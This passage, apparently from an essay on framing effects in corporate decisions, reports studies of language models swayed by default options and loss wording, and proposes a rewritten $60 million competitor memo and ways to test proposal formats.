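A firm could ask a second AI system to review a draft, but the reviewer may respond to the same framing and defaults as the executive. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested seven models in two games. In one, each of four players takes up to 30 tokens from a shared pool that loses value if the group takes too many. In the other, each player contributes up to 30 tokens to a project that needs 60 in total. The prompt contained a pre-filled number, followed by one of four sentences. The table shows, in percentage points, how much pre-filling a number raised the average probability that a model would choose it.

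| Sentence after the pre-filled number | Taking from the pool | Contributing to the project |
|---|---|---|
| It is pre-selected, but you can change it | 52.9 | 41.2 |
| It is pre-filled; keep it or choose another | 70.3 | 43.3 |
| It is shown by default; select whatever you prefer | 41.5 | 14.9 |
| The system suggests it; choose the number you prefer | 69.9 | 32.1 |

All four sentences let the model choose another number, yet small changes in phrasing had large effects. In the pool game, there is no strategic reason to take 26 tokens. When 26 was the default, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, chose it with 90 percent probability after the second sentence and 0 percent after the third, but GPT-5.1 chose it at least 92 percent of the time after each of the four. Testing a reviewer with one phrasing would therefore reveal little about how it responds to another.

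These were one-shot games rather than memos, and the models had to answer without explanation. The GPT models ran with their reasoning turned off, and none of the seven is among today's leading systems. A current model that reasons at length might resist defaults better. Still, if a model reviews "Plan A (recommended)" and agrees, its agreement is weak evidence that Plan A is right.

Gain and loss wording can distort a reviewer's scores too. Zhang and colleagues found that models rated the same action 0.29 points riskier on a five-point scale under loss wording, and that stating both probabilities reduced a similar shift to nearly zero. A firm should therefore give the reviewer both outcomes, remove the default and the "recommended" label, and ask for its own choice before showing it the draft's recommendation. It should also repeat the request with the plans in the opposite order, and have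 a person look at the memo again if the answers differ. Matching answers may only reflect a bias toward fashionable strategies that the two systems share.

It is safer to have the reviewer list every outcome that the draft describes from only one side, such as a success rate without the failure rate, and add the other side. This takes little judgment, and the executive's staff can check the added figures by subtraction.

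### The $60 million memo rewritten

Suppose the firm's loan terms require it to keep at least $50 million of the $60 million. The first page of the memo, titled "Response to a new competitor", could read:

> A new competitor could take $60 million of our annual profit. We have found two responses, and neither starts until you choose it. Plan A keeps $20 million and loses $40 million for certain. Plan B has a one-in-three chance of keeping all $60 million and losing nothing, and a two-in-three chance of keeping nothing and losing all $60 million. On average, each plan keeps $20 million and loses $40 million. Plan A is certain to breach our loan terms, and Plan B has a two-in-three chance of breaching them. We ask you to write down why you might prefer each plan, and then your provisional choice. You can also reject both or ask for another plan. The finance director will call on Friday if you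 haven't answered, because we could lose the full $60 million if we do nothing.

The second page would give the assessments on the board's criteria, followed by the drafter's recommendation and reasons. The executive would then confirm or change the provisional choice. An approval system could withhold the second page until the executive has saved an answer, to prevent skipping ahead.

The memo's title uses neither "threat" nor "opportunity", but the memo still isn't perfectly neutral. The description of Plan A puts "keeps" before "loses", and someone chose to put the loan terms on the first page. Those terms may well move the executive toward Plan B, and they should, because they are a reason to prefer it rather than an effect of wording.

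### Time and missing tests

The notes and the provisional choice might take three minutes. For an executive with forty items in a day, that adds two hours, and people would soon fill in the boxes without thinking. If the firm used them only for its 20 largest proposals, they would take one hour a year. Scoring each of those proposals for two hours would add another 40 hours. Giving both outcomes takes the executive almost no time, so it makes sense for every memo.

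None of the experiments described here tested these practices in a real approval. The one in which senior managers drew causal maps came closest, but they were responding to a scenario. The evidence on notes comes from online workers choosing imaginary apartment upgrades, and the evidence for the scoring protocol comes from hiring. There is especially little evidence on boards. Only two of the 100 experiments that Fasolo and colleagues reviewed involved groups, and discussion in pairs did not reduce the effect of framing among the aid economists.

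A firm could test a new proposal format on a past proposal, without risking a real decision. Some managers would read the proposal in the old format and others in the new one. Within each group, half would read a version drafted to favor Plan A and half a version drafted to favor Plan B. If the new format works, the gap in approval between the two versions should be smaller in the group that used it. Several firms may have to pool their results to get enough managers.
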